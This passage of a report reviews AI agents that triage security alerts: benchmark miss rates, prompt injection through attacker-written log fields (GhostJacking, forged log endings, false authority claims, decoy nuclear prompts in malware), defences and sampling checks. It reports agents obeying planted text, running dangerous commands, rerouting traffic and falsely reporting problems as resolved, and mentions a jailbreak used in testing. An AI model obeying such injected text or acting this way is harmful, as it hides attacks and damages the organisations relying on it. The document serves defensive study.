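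The fall from 91 missed alerts to 7 must therefore come from the Strategist, including its instructions and the way it receives evidence. A smaller test on 300 alerts supports this. The Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. It escalated five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system, but used less than a fifth of the tokens. The test was too small to show whether the Adversary contributed anything.

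According to the Strategist's instructions, a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation. The Strategist must try other searches if the first ones find little, and must not treat a lack of related events as evidence of safety. The instructions also include a reminder that in a scan, the alert itself may hold the only sign of an attack, such as the name of an attacker's tool.

The five other approaches had the same alerts, model and tools as AIDA, but Tsegai and colleagues don't report giving them this guidance. Direct-Prompt with better instructions might do nearly as well as AIDA and would be much cheaper, but the researchers didn't publish that comparison.

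AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. On the same 300 alerts, its results with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched those with GPT-4.1. With the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, it missed 39% of the attack alerts, about the same share as Direct-Prompt missed with GPT-4.1 in the main test. With Gemma4 31B, it caught all 54 attack alerts but escalated about 31 harmless ones.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) also found that dividing the work among agents reduced needless escalations. The researchers, several of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, tested their system on alerts from real companies. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, it raised F1 on alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the reported false positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. The median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. The main results don't include recall, and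 the definition of a false positive is unclear. Read literally, it would count alerts that the system had wrongly closed.

### Two rules account for nearly all the attack alerts

Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 220 came from two rules that report web server errors. None of the 1,022 harmless alerts came from either rule. A fixed filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would have caught those 220 attack alerts with no false positives. Its F1 would have been 0.989, higher than AIDA's.

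Nobody could have known this without the labels, and the filter would be useless at a company whose visitors often follow broken links. But the sample has no harmless web errors for the agents to confuse with the attack, so an agent could do very well just by becoming more suspicious of web errors. The Strategist's advice about scans may have had that effect. The researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

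Only five attack alerts came from anything other than web scanning. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of the five, so AIDA's entire advantage in this test comes from web scanning alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts about the scan for network services and one of the two about the intruder gaining higher privileges. Those two are probably the most serious alerts in the sample.

One attack can also set off many alerts, so missing 40% of the attack alerts doesn't mean missing 40% of attacks. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 directory enumeration alerts, so an analyst would have heard about the scan. Many teams wouldn't want 86 escalations about it, since strangers scan public websites constantly. A missed alert matters much more if it is the only one an attack sets off.

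Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second set of logs with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of 337 alerts, 20 belonged to the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts. The result is encouraging because the researchers hadn't changed the instructions, but with one miss in 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%. They didn't run the five other approaches on these logs.

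Attacks were also far more common in the main sample than successful attacks were at the Illinois centre, although failed attempts, which would include most scans, were common there too. If a queue of 10,000 alerts contained 100 attack alerts, AIDA would escalate about 97 of them and 116 harmless ones at the same error rates. Its precision would fall from 94.8% to about 45%, but most teams could still manage that number of escalations.

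The agents could search only the SIEM. They couldn't check a travel calendar, read staff messages or find out whether somebody had planned a change. Databricks and Anthropic both consider such context essential, so the 40.4% isn't an estimate of how often those companies' agents miss attacks. The researchers also didn't have people triage the same alerts, which would have shown how hard the alerts were.

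### When the agent is given the evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) presents SIABench, a test that includes 135 network alerts. For each alert, the agent gets the evidence at the start, in a file of recorded network traffic that it can examine with ordinary analysis tools.

The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 98% and 96% of alerts correctly in a first set of 100, half of them attacks. In a second set of 35, they sorted 97.1% and 88.6% correctly.

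The two tests can't establish that agents judge evidence well and only have trouble finding it, because the tests also differ in other ways. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4.1, and the choice of model made a large difference even with the evidence supplied. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, scored only 75% and 51.4%.

The alerts may also have been easier. In the first set, the harmless and malicious traffic came from separate recordings, so an agent could judge the whole file without working out what had caused a particular alert. The second set had only five attacks, and all four models tested missed one of them.

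The ALERT-BENCH results are also evidence against the simple explanation. Even when GPT-4.1 had found some records, it closed roughly three in ten attack alerts under ReAct and Direct-Prompt. But those records may not have been the relevant ones. A better test would give GPT-4.1 the relevant records for the same 1,247 alerts and count the remaining mistakes.

SIABench also includes 25 longer investigations with 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network or which file the attacker ran. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per case, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Even with the evidence available, an agent can fail an investigation that takes several steps. If it fails to extract one file, for example, it may be unable to answer any later question about that file.

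GPT-5 also produced policy-violation errors in this test. The researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety rules) to make sure it finished every case. A security team could hardly rely on a jailbreak during a real incident.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 was already an old model when ALERT-BENCH appeared, and newer models have done better on a test of finding evidence in logs. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) had agents answer questions by searching 57 tables of logs from a fictional company that had suffered eight simulated attacks. A correct answer scored 1, and an answer that got only part of the way scored less. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338, GPT-5.1 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.606. These newer models would probably miss fewer alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

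We can learn less about triage from the scores in another test, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025). It gave models multiple-choice questions about malware and about reports on attackers, but none asked whether to close an alert. Models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right and 43% to 53% of the questions about reports. An answer counted only if the model chose every correct option and no wrong ones.

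A trial with a much newer model suggests that the problem remains. In November 2026 Canale tested Gemini 4, set to a low level of reasoning, on alerts from a simulated company. The model received up to 25 of the events behind each alert and information about the people and devices involved. It removed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts for which the events it received included part of an attack. The model left no alert open for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught.

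A current model given the evidence closed 36% of attack alerts, close to Direct-Prompt's 40.4%. When Gemini 4 could investigate with tools, it still closed 18 of the 46 attack alerts it saw, though it lost 9 of the 39 attacks, down from 12 without them. Canale deliberately included harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as launches and reorganisations, which may make this test harder than SIABench.

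An agent can also do well when it has to find its own evidence. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases based on the company's past incidents. It missed only 14 of 475 attacks, but it raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. The results for each type of attack imply about 100 false alarms rather than 85, and the researchers don't explain the difference. They built both the agent and the test, and they don't name the model.

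The results show how much the two kinds of error vary:

| Test and system | Evidence | Attacks closed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, Direct-Prompt with GPT-4.1 | Agent searches | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA with GPT-4.1 | Agent searches | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5, first set | Supplied | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0 of 50 |
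| Canale, Gemini 4 | Supplied | 21 of 59 (36%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
| Begimher and colleagues, unnamed model | Agent searches | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |

The alerts were too different for the rows to be used to rank the systems. But the results show that an agent can miss far fewer than 40% of attacks, and that a low miss rate can come with many false alarms. Given 10,000 alerts that included 100 attacks, the Amazon agent would, at its error rates, send analysts 97 of the attacks and more than 2,600 harmless alerts.

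Begimher and colleagues also report that experienced analysts working under time pressure recognise roughly 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. These figures come from SOC records, and the analysts didn't judge the same cases as the agent. If these figures are about right, analysts miss 10% to 15% of attacks, so Direct-Prompt and Gemini 4 did much worse than an analyst would, at least on the alerts they received.

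*REFINE* (2026) uses analysts' decisions as the correct answers. Its system learns from past alerts at a large company and must escalate every alert in its training set that the analysts escalated. This stops it from dismissing attacks in that set that the analysts caught but, as with Salesforce's test of SATA, a comparison with the analysts' decisions can't reveal attacks that they missed.

A team can also limit the damage by keeping the riskiest decisions out of the model's hands. In Canale's best design, ordinary software combines related warnings into a risk score and sends every high-scoring alert straight to analysts. Gemini 4 reviews only the rest, and may close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks, and only 25 of them depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed parts of attacks, but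 at least one alert stayed open for every attack, so analysts could still have found them all. In three further periods, 23 attacks depended on the model's verdict, and it missed four of them.

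## Attacks that reach the agent through logs and alerts

In the tests described so far, agents mistakenly closed alerts about real attacks. Attackers can also try to cause this mistake, because they supply some of the text in security logs. This is a form of prompt injection, and it can work even if the attacker never gets into the company's systems.

### Evidence that attackers help to write

A web server records the URL each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives. A login service records each user name tried, even if no such user exists. Error logs often include the input that caused the error. Anyone who can reach these services can therefore put text of their choice into the logs. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that an attacker can do this without special access, just by sending input that makes an application fail.

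Text in an attacker's request can reach an agent even if a firewall blocks the request. The firewall normally records what it refused so that analysts can see who is attacking, and an agent may read that record later. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists other places where outsiders can write, including error trackers, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets.

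In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) compare injection through logs with injection through web pages and documents, where an attacker has to put the text somewhere the agent will later look. Logging delivers the text without that extra step, and one request can carry both an attack and an instruction to ignore it. The agent can't skip the suspicious fields because they are the evidence it has to examine.

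In the payroll clerk's case, the intruder could have named the forwarding rule to suggest that the IT department had approved it. A careful analyst would check with the IT department, but a model might accept the name as proof of approval.

The harm depends on what the agent does with the text. The agent may call an attack harmless, so nobody investigates. It may give analysts false details, so they investigate the wrong thing. Or it may use its tools to do damage. A defence that prevents one of these can be useless against another.

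### Hiding an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested the first harm with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. They gave it three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. For each task, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of them malicious, and added text addressed to the model to one field of every malicious entry. They tried four kinds of text and four levels of defence on each task, which gives 48 combinations.

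Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as benign. False claims of authority did so for 68% of the malicious entries when there was no defence. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a forged verdict worked on only 17% of classifications but corrupted 96% of summaries.

The corrupted summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. They rarely labelled it explicitly as benign, so a monitor that checked only for such labels would have missed nearly all of them. Summarizing gives the model more freedom than classifying, because the model has to select what matters and choose the wording.

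The defences reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes kinds of text that almost never worked. An attacker can send several requests with different wording, so the most effective kind for each task matters more. These rates, calculated from the published results, are much higher:

| Defence | Average of all four kinds of text | Most effective kind for each task |
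|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marked fields and a fixed output form | 11.8% | 30% |

The fixed form is no better than the keyword filter on the second measure, though the small difference between them could be due to chance.

The results come from one model that was tested on artificial logs and could not search for other evidence, so they may not carry over to newer models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulation, based on earlier research, that predicted blunt orders would work on 92% of undefended classifications, but the real figure was zero.

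*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, which Nakajima presented at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, describes attacks on an agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that investigators use to collect evidence from computers. The attacker already controls one Windows computer and leaves instructions in places an investigator would examine, such as the list of scheduled tasks. When the agent reads the list, it encounters an instruction to report that it found no threat.

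Nakajima ran this attack 800 times, using four models and four ways of asking for the investigation. It succeeded in up to 100% of trials when the request was informal, but in 0% to 12% when the analyst set out the steps and required the answer in an exact format.

The format may not be the only reason the model resisted the attack. The structured request also listed the warning signs to look for, and its sample answer already called the computer suspicious. A model that copied the sample would have resisted the attack without examining anything. Trials on clean computers would have revealed such copying, but Nakajima reports none.

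### False details in a report

An agent can also report an attack but get its details wrong. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, by a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, describes three demonstrations from August 2025, each with a different, unnamed model. All three models summarised a log entry but replaced the real source address with one the attacker had chosen. One model also reported that a failed login came from an unrelated payroll computer.

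An analyst who believed the payroll summary might isolate that computer while the attack continued elsewhere. If an agent isolated computers automatically, the attacker could choose which ones it disconnected. Nakajima demonstrated a similar attack, in which the agent called a legitimate Windows task malicious and invented reasons.

LevelBlue shows one success with each model and no success rates, so its demonstrations establish only that the attack is possible. They also used log fields that can hold a surprising amount of text. The consultant found that Windows recorded user names much longer than its documentation suggested and reported this to Microsoft, which decided it didn't need an immediate fix.

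### GhostJacking: when the agent can also act

Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated the third harm at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. Its attack, which its researchers called GhostJacking, used AI coding agents that engineers had connected to three widely used platforms: Cloudflare, which filters and routes web traffic; Datadog, which monitors software; and Sentry, which collects error reports.

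| Platform | What the agent read | What else it could do | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Records of requests the firewall had blocked | Change the company's Cloudflare settings | Sent web and email traffic to the attacker's domain |
| Datadog | Error logs and alerts | Run commands | Ran the attacker's program, which stole cloud credentials |
| Sentry | Error reports analysed by Sentry's own agent | Run commands | Ran the attacker's program |

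In the Cloudflare demonstration, the firewall blocked the attacker's request. An analyst later asked the agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistook the attacker's text for a genuine finding, changed the records that direct the company's traffic and reported the problem as resolved. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6.

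SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports this as nine times out of ten, but neither outlet gives the number of trials. If there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program. Something similar could happen in any system where one agent relies on another's findings, unless a reviewer checks the original evidence.

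These were laboratory tests, and Tenet has a commercial interest in alarming results. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable, but its figures, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, count all the companies that use each platform, whether or not they have connected an agent to it. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be open to the attack, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

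Tenet reported the attacks to all three platforms in June. Tenet says the platforms fixed what they could but acknowledge that they can't remove the underlying problem on their end. SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine quote no reply from Cloudflare or Datadog. Sentry had already responded to an earlier Tenet report about false error messages. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry called a fix at the root "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one specific piece of text.

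Sentry has a point, because an error tracker has to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers, and its vendor can't tell which sentences in them another company's agent will obey. The company that connects the agent decides what else the agent can do.

### Why one model scored both 0% and 90%

Four months before the DEF CON demonstration, Shah tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on attacks of the same kind, and it never ran a planted command. Shah's test set, LogJack, consists of 32 attack texts and 10 harmless ones, placed among realistic entries in cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Eight models acted as debugging agents that could investigate and fix problems. Each model faced every text five times, for a total of 160 attack trials per model. Shah's software intercepted the models' commands, so none took effect.

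| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

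The attackers' text did influence Sonnet, despite its zero. Sonnet ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attack trials but in none of the harmless ones. It recognised the injection in most trials, but recognising an injection evidently doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a command was suspicious, removed the part that sent data to an outside address and still tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

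The attacks don't fully explain Llama's high rate. It also ran dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless texts, some of which described completed repairs. An agent that runs any command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

The gap between Sonnet's 0% in LogJack and its 90% in Tenet's test probably has several causes. Shah wrote the 32 texts in advance and didn't revise them in response to a model's refusals. Tenet also had one AI session attack another, and found that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. SecurityWeek doesn't say whether the text for the Cloudflare attack came from this process, but a determined attacker could use it. The two tests also used different agent software and different tools.

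Sonnet's score in LogJack therefore shows that it can resist those 32 texts, but an attacker who keeps trying might still succeed. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are the most recent Claude models in these tests. Anthropic and other developers have since released newer models, but there seem to be no published tests of log injection on them.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Criminals and state-backed groups have started to write text aimed at defenders' AI tools. The security company ESET found a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine that contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. The request was meant to make an AI code scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the script belongs to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets the transport and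 energy sectors. Unlike the attacks above, this one only has to trigger a refusal and doesn't have to persuade the model of anything.

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found the same trick in Hades, malware that spreads through shared code. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026) says that a Claude model stopped its analysis in testing. A refusal hides the attack only if a company's software treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) includes an assessment that the trick works on systems that first hand a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. Ordinary methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what a program does, still detect the malware.

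One attempt in early 2026 was closer to an attack on a triage agent. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes malicious contributions to Datadog's public code. According to a summary on sysdesign-wiki (2026), an attacker's AI agent submitted an issue report that told Datadog's sorting agent to ignore its instructions and relabel every issue. The sorting agent, a Claude model, recognised the report as malicious and continued its normal work. The attacking agent probed nine projects at six organisations in about five days, so attempts like this take little effort.

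These cases involved files and public issue reports. There seems to be no confirmed case outside a laboratory in which text in a log took over a security team's agent, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* reports none for GhostJacking. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a wrongly closed alert is easy to overlook.

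### Which defence limits which harm

Defences differ mainly in whether they try to stop the model from being fooled or limit what happens when it is:

| Defence | Hidden attack | Misleading report | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted fields | Reduces it | Reduces it slightly | Unreliable |
| Fixed output form | Reduces it in most tests | Protects details that ordinary code fills in | No effect on an agent's other tools |
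| Separating the reader from the actor | None | None | Strong, if little text passes between them |
| Narrow permissions | Only if the agent can't close alerts | None | Strong |
| Approval by a person | Only if it covers closing alerts | None | Strong, if the person sees the real action |

**Marking untrusted fields.** The software labels each part of the log and tells the model that the contents are data, not instructions. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, this cut the success rate of false authority claims against classification from 68% to 15%, but forged log endings still corrupted 75% of summaries, down from 96%. Labeling is also not enough to protect an agent that can act. In Tenet's earlier tests on Sentry, coding agents ran the attacker's program even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

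Filters that look for injected instructions are an alternative, but they did badly on logs. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of Shah's 32 attack texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. The timestamps and service names around an instruction seem to make it look routine. When Shah reported this, Google replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its rewards programme.

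**Fixed output forms.** The agent has to choose from a list of verdicts or fill in set fields. Nakajima's results are encouraging, but Pandey and Bhujang's are mixed. When they limited the classifier to fixed labels, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% with marked fields alone. A list of verdicts stops the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the model can still choose the wrong verdict.

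A form probably helps more if it asks for evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict, and not letting it recommend doing nothing without evidence that software can check. The form could also prevent LevelBlue's attack if ordinary code copied the source address and computer name straight from the log, so that the model could not change them.

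One defence is to split the work between two agents. The first reads the logs but has no tools that change anything, and the second can make changes but never sees the raw text. This would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, which needed a single agent that could do both. The split can still fail if the first agent passes the attacker's text to the second. In the Sentry demonstration, it did so inside a recommendation. The first agent should therefore pass on only choices from a fixed list, such as "suspend this account", and ordinary code should copy in the account name.

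The security company Sophos considers such designs promising, but wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted them. A company can build a simpler version itself. Cloudflare (2026), for example, describes agents that analyse alerts for its customers. Fixed software gathers the evidence, and the models interpret it and make recommendations to human analysts. An attacker's text can still distort a recommendation, but the models don't need tools that change a customer's systems.

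Narrow permissions prevent some attacks, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. When Nakajima gave the agent the ordinary investigator's role in Velociraptor instead of an administrator's, the attacks that ran programs and spread to other computers stopped working, but those that hid evidence or misled the analyst still worked. TRM Labs similarly gives its agent only the tools that suit each task.

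Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than instructing it not to make changes. In LogJack, telling the models to investigate but not fix anything reduced the rate at which they ran planted commands to below 2% for seven of the eight models, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. An agent with read-only access could not have changed anything, even if it had tried to run a planted command.

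Tenet also recommends blocking an agent's outbound network connections by default. That would have stopped the attacks on Datadog and Sentry users, which required the agent to download a program. It would probably not have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the settings through a connection the company had approved.

IANS also advises companies to give each agent its own account. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the records of an attack may show only that the engineer changed the settings. A separate account lets investigators find out what the agent did and reverse it, though it doesn't prevent any of the three harms.

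**Approval of actions.** A person has to confirm each change, as at TRM Labs. The request should show the exact change, because an agent that has accepted a false finding will also give a false reason for the change. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent's explanation made the change look like a routine repair, and an approver would have had a much better chance of stopping it after seeing the new destination for the company's email. Shah suggests that ordinary software should sort the requests first, letting an agent read freely, sending changes to a person, and blocking commands that alter access rights.

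Approval, separation and narrow permissions, even combined, do little to keep an attack from being hidden if the agent may still close alerts on its own. A hidden attack is the most serious of the three harms for an agent that only triages, and the defences against it are the weakest.

A company could partly defend against these attacks by keeping some verdicts away from the model. If ordinary software sends every high-scoring alert straight to analysts, as in Canale's best design, text in a log can't change that routing, provided that the score doesn't depend on text the attacker controls. The company could also treat an injection as evidence of an attack. Ordinary visitors have no reason to put instructions for an AI system in a user name or a web address, so an agent that detects any should escalate the alert whatever else it finds. In LogJack, Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 72%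 of its trials and Opus 4.6 in 80%, but GPT-4o in only 9% and Llama in none.

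## How to check an agent's work, and what the checks can show

An agent may close an alert about a real attack because it misjudged the evidence, or because an attacker misled it with text in the log. The alert is then one of thousands of closed alerts that people may never read. The companies in the earlier sections check their agents' work in several ways, but most of these checks can't find this kind of mistake.

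### What each check can find

| Check | Used by | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with analysts' past verdicts | Salesforce | Cases where the agent and the analyst disagreed | Attacks that both closed |
| Analysts' labels on escalated alerts | Databricks | Needless escalations | Attacks the agent closed |
| A second model that reviews findings | Slack | Findings that the evidence doesn't support | Mistakes both models make, or evidence nobody retrieved |
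| Stored transcripts | Anthropic, Databricks | The cause of a mistake that somebody suspects | Mistakes nobody looks for |
| Tests written after failures | TRM Labs | The return of a known failure | Failures nobody has noticed |
| Human review of some verdicts | Salesforce, Anthropic | Any mistake in the cases reviewed | Mistakes in all the other cases |

The most direct way to find attacks the agent missed in new alerts is to have a person read some of the alerts it closed. Salesforce and Anthropic both have staff review verdicts, but neither has published how many they review, how they choose them or how many mistakes they have found.

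### The missing labels

Databricks tunes its agents on analysts' labels, but analysts label only escalated alerts. Attacks in the other alerts go unlabelled, so tuning on these labels can hide a growing number of missed attacks.

Suppose a queue receives 10,000 alerts a month, 100 of them from real attacks. In the first month, the agent escalates 400 alerts, and analysts label 80 as attacks and 320 as false positives. The team then tells the agent to close alerts that resemble those 320. It replays the labelled cases, finds that the new prompt still escalates all 80 known attacks, and starts using it. But some of the next month's attacks resemble the harmless alerts:

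| | Before tuning | After tuning | Can the team see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts escalated | 400 | 120 | Yes |
| False positives among them | 320 (80%) | 60 (50%) | Yes |
| Attacks escalated | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Attacks closed as harmless | 20 | 40 | No |

The agent now misses twice as many attacks, even though it seems to have improved. The only visible warning is that analysts confirmed 60 attacks instead of 80, which could also mean attackers were less active. The 40 missed attacks don't enter the test set, so the next round of tuning could make the problem worse.

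*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes an agent at a university's security operations center that was unsure about a series of alerts on Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a computer reachable from the internet. Analysts closed 15 of the alerts as harmless because students often set up such tunnels. An agent tuned on those decisions would probably close the next tunnel alert too, even if an intruder had created the tunnel.

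The same doubt applies to the sharp fall in false positives that Databricks reports for one alert source. The agents may have become better at recognising harmless alerts, but we can't tell from the labels whether they also missed more attacks. Shapton and colleagues write that Databricks plans to let analysts label closed and monitored alerts as well, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

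### How many closed alerts to read

A team can estimate its missed attacks by reading a random sample of closed alerts. Let p be the share of closed alerts that are real attacks. The probability that a random sample of n contains none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

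Databricks's agents closed or monitored about 17,400 of their 18,000 alerts. If analysts read 300 of these at random and found no attacks, the upper bound would be 1%, or about 174 missed attacks. The true number could be zero, but the sample couldn't rule out 174. At ten minutes per alert, the estimate for low-severity alerts in *From Hype to ROI*, larger samples soon become expensive:

| Alerts read, with no attack found | Upper bound on p | Missed attacks still possible | Hours of reading |
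|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 522 | 17 |
| 300 | 1% | 174 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 52 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 | 500 |

Attacks are so rare that a bound of 1% still allows very poor recall. If the agents' 580 or so escalations included 115 real attacks, as in the earlier illustration, and they missed the 174 that the bound allows, they would have caught only 40%. To show that the agents had caught at least 90%, analysts would need a sample of about 4,000 with no missed attacks. Reading it would take nearly 700 hours, about a tenth of the 6,500 hours that Databricks says it saved. A company might do this once, but it is unlikely to do it after every change to a prompt.

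If the sample of 300 contains one attack, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 275 missed attacks. But the team can then search the other closed alerts for the same pattern.

These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every attack they read. At the miss rates in Bono's phishing trial (17% without the agent's verdict, 46% with a wrong one), finding no attacks in a sample of 300 would be consistent with up to about 210 missed attacks if reviewers couldn't see the agent's verdict, and about 320 if they could. Hiding the verdict takes almost no effort and makes the sample much more informative.

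### Sampling by risk

A team can find more mistakes with the same effort by concentrating on the closures most likely to be wrong. These might include alerts with low confidence scores, new kinds of alert, and alerts that the agent closed after its searches found nothing. In the ALERT-BENCH test, about 18% of the alerts in that last group were attacks.

Suppose the 17,400 closed alerts include 40 attacks, 30 of them in a risky group of 1,400. A random sample of 300 has about an even chance of containing no attacks. If the team instead reads 200 alerts from the risky group and 100 from the rest, it can expect to find about four attacks.

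The disadvantage is a weaker guarantee about the other 16,000 alerts. Even if the 100 from that group are all harmless, up to 3% of the group, or 480 alerts, could still be attacks. The team also has to weight its results. It read one in seven of the risky alerts, so each attack it found there represents about seven. Without weighting, four attacks in 300 alerts would give a miss rate of 1.3%, when the true rate in this example is 0.23%.

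### Planting attacks

A team can measure recall with less work by running harmless simulated attacks and counting how many the agent escalates. To simulate the payroll clerk's case, a tester could sign in to an account from another country and create a rule that forwards mail to an address the security team controls. If the team ran 60 such tests and the agent escalated them all, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for attacks of that kind below about 5%.

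Testing an agent shows only how it handles the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. For ideas, testers could use the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which describes a team that uses AI to find how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses. Testers should also plant instructions in the logs the agent reads, because an agent that recognises ordinary attacks may still obey instructions written by an attacker.

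A test has to look like a real incident. In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A test account could also reveal the test. An agent that looks up a user's past alerts, as Databricks's agents do, might find that the account has a long history of security tests and close the alert for that reason.

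Planted attacks also test the detection tools and the analysts. When one is missed, the team should record whether no alert appeared, the agent closed the alert, or an analyst dismissed it after the agent escalated it. Some attacks at the Illinois center could not be detected from the network alerts, so a better triage agent would not have helped with those. If an agent can disable accounts, someone has to be ready to reverse its response to the test.

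### Retesting after a change

Evidence about an agent applies to the version that produced it. If a team changes the model or prompt the day after reading a sample of 300 closed alerts, the sample provides little evidence about the new version. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test agents continuously, including when their models, tools or access change, and to keep a way to return to an earlier version.

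To test a new version of an agent, the team can first replay stored cases, but these contain few of the attacks that the old version missed. The team can also run both versions on the same new alerts and read the alerts they disagree on. If the new version closes 120 alerts that the old one escalated, reading them takes about 20 hours at ten minutes each. Any attack among them is one the team would have missed because of the change. This comparison measures the effect of the change but not the total number of missed attacks, because nobody reads the alerts that both versions close.

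The team should run each version several times because, as Shapton and colleagues point out, the same alert can produce different results on different runs. Otherwise, the team may mistake chance variation for an effect of the new prompt.

Retesting is also necessary when nobody has changed the agent, because accuracy can fall within a week, as it did in the test on CrowdStrike data.

### Google's quality agents

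In October 2025 Google was evaluating "quality" agents to check other agents' work against its security policies and best practices. Chuvakin and Swierad say these would be especially useful where one agent's output becomes another's input, because they could stop a mistake from spreading. Google also has Gemini models summarise completed tickets and highlight those that agents handled in ways the team didn't expect. Google uses these cases to update its training data.

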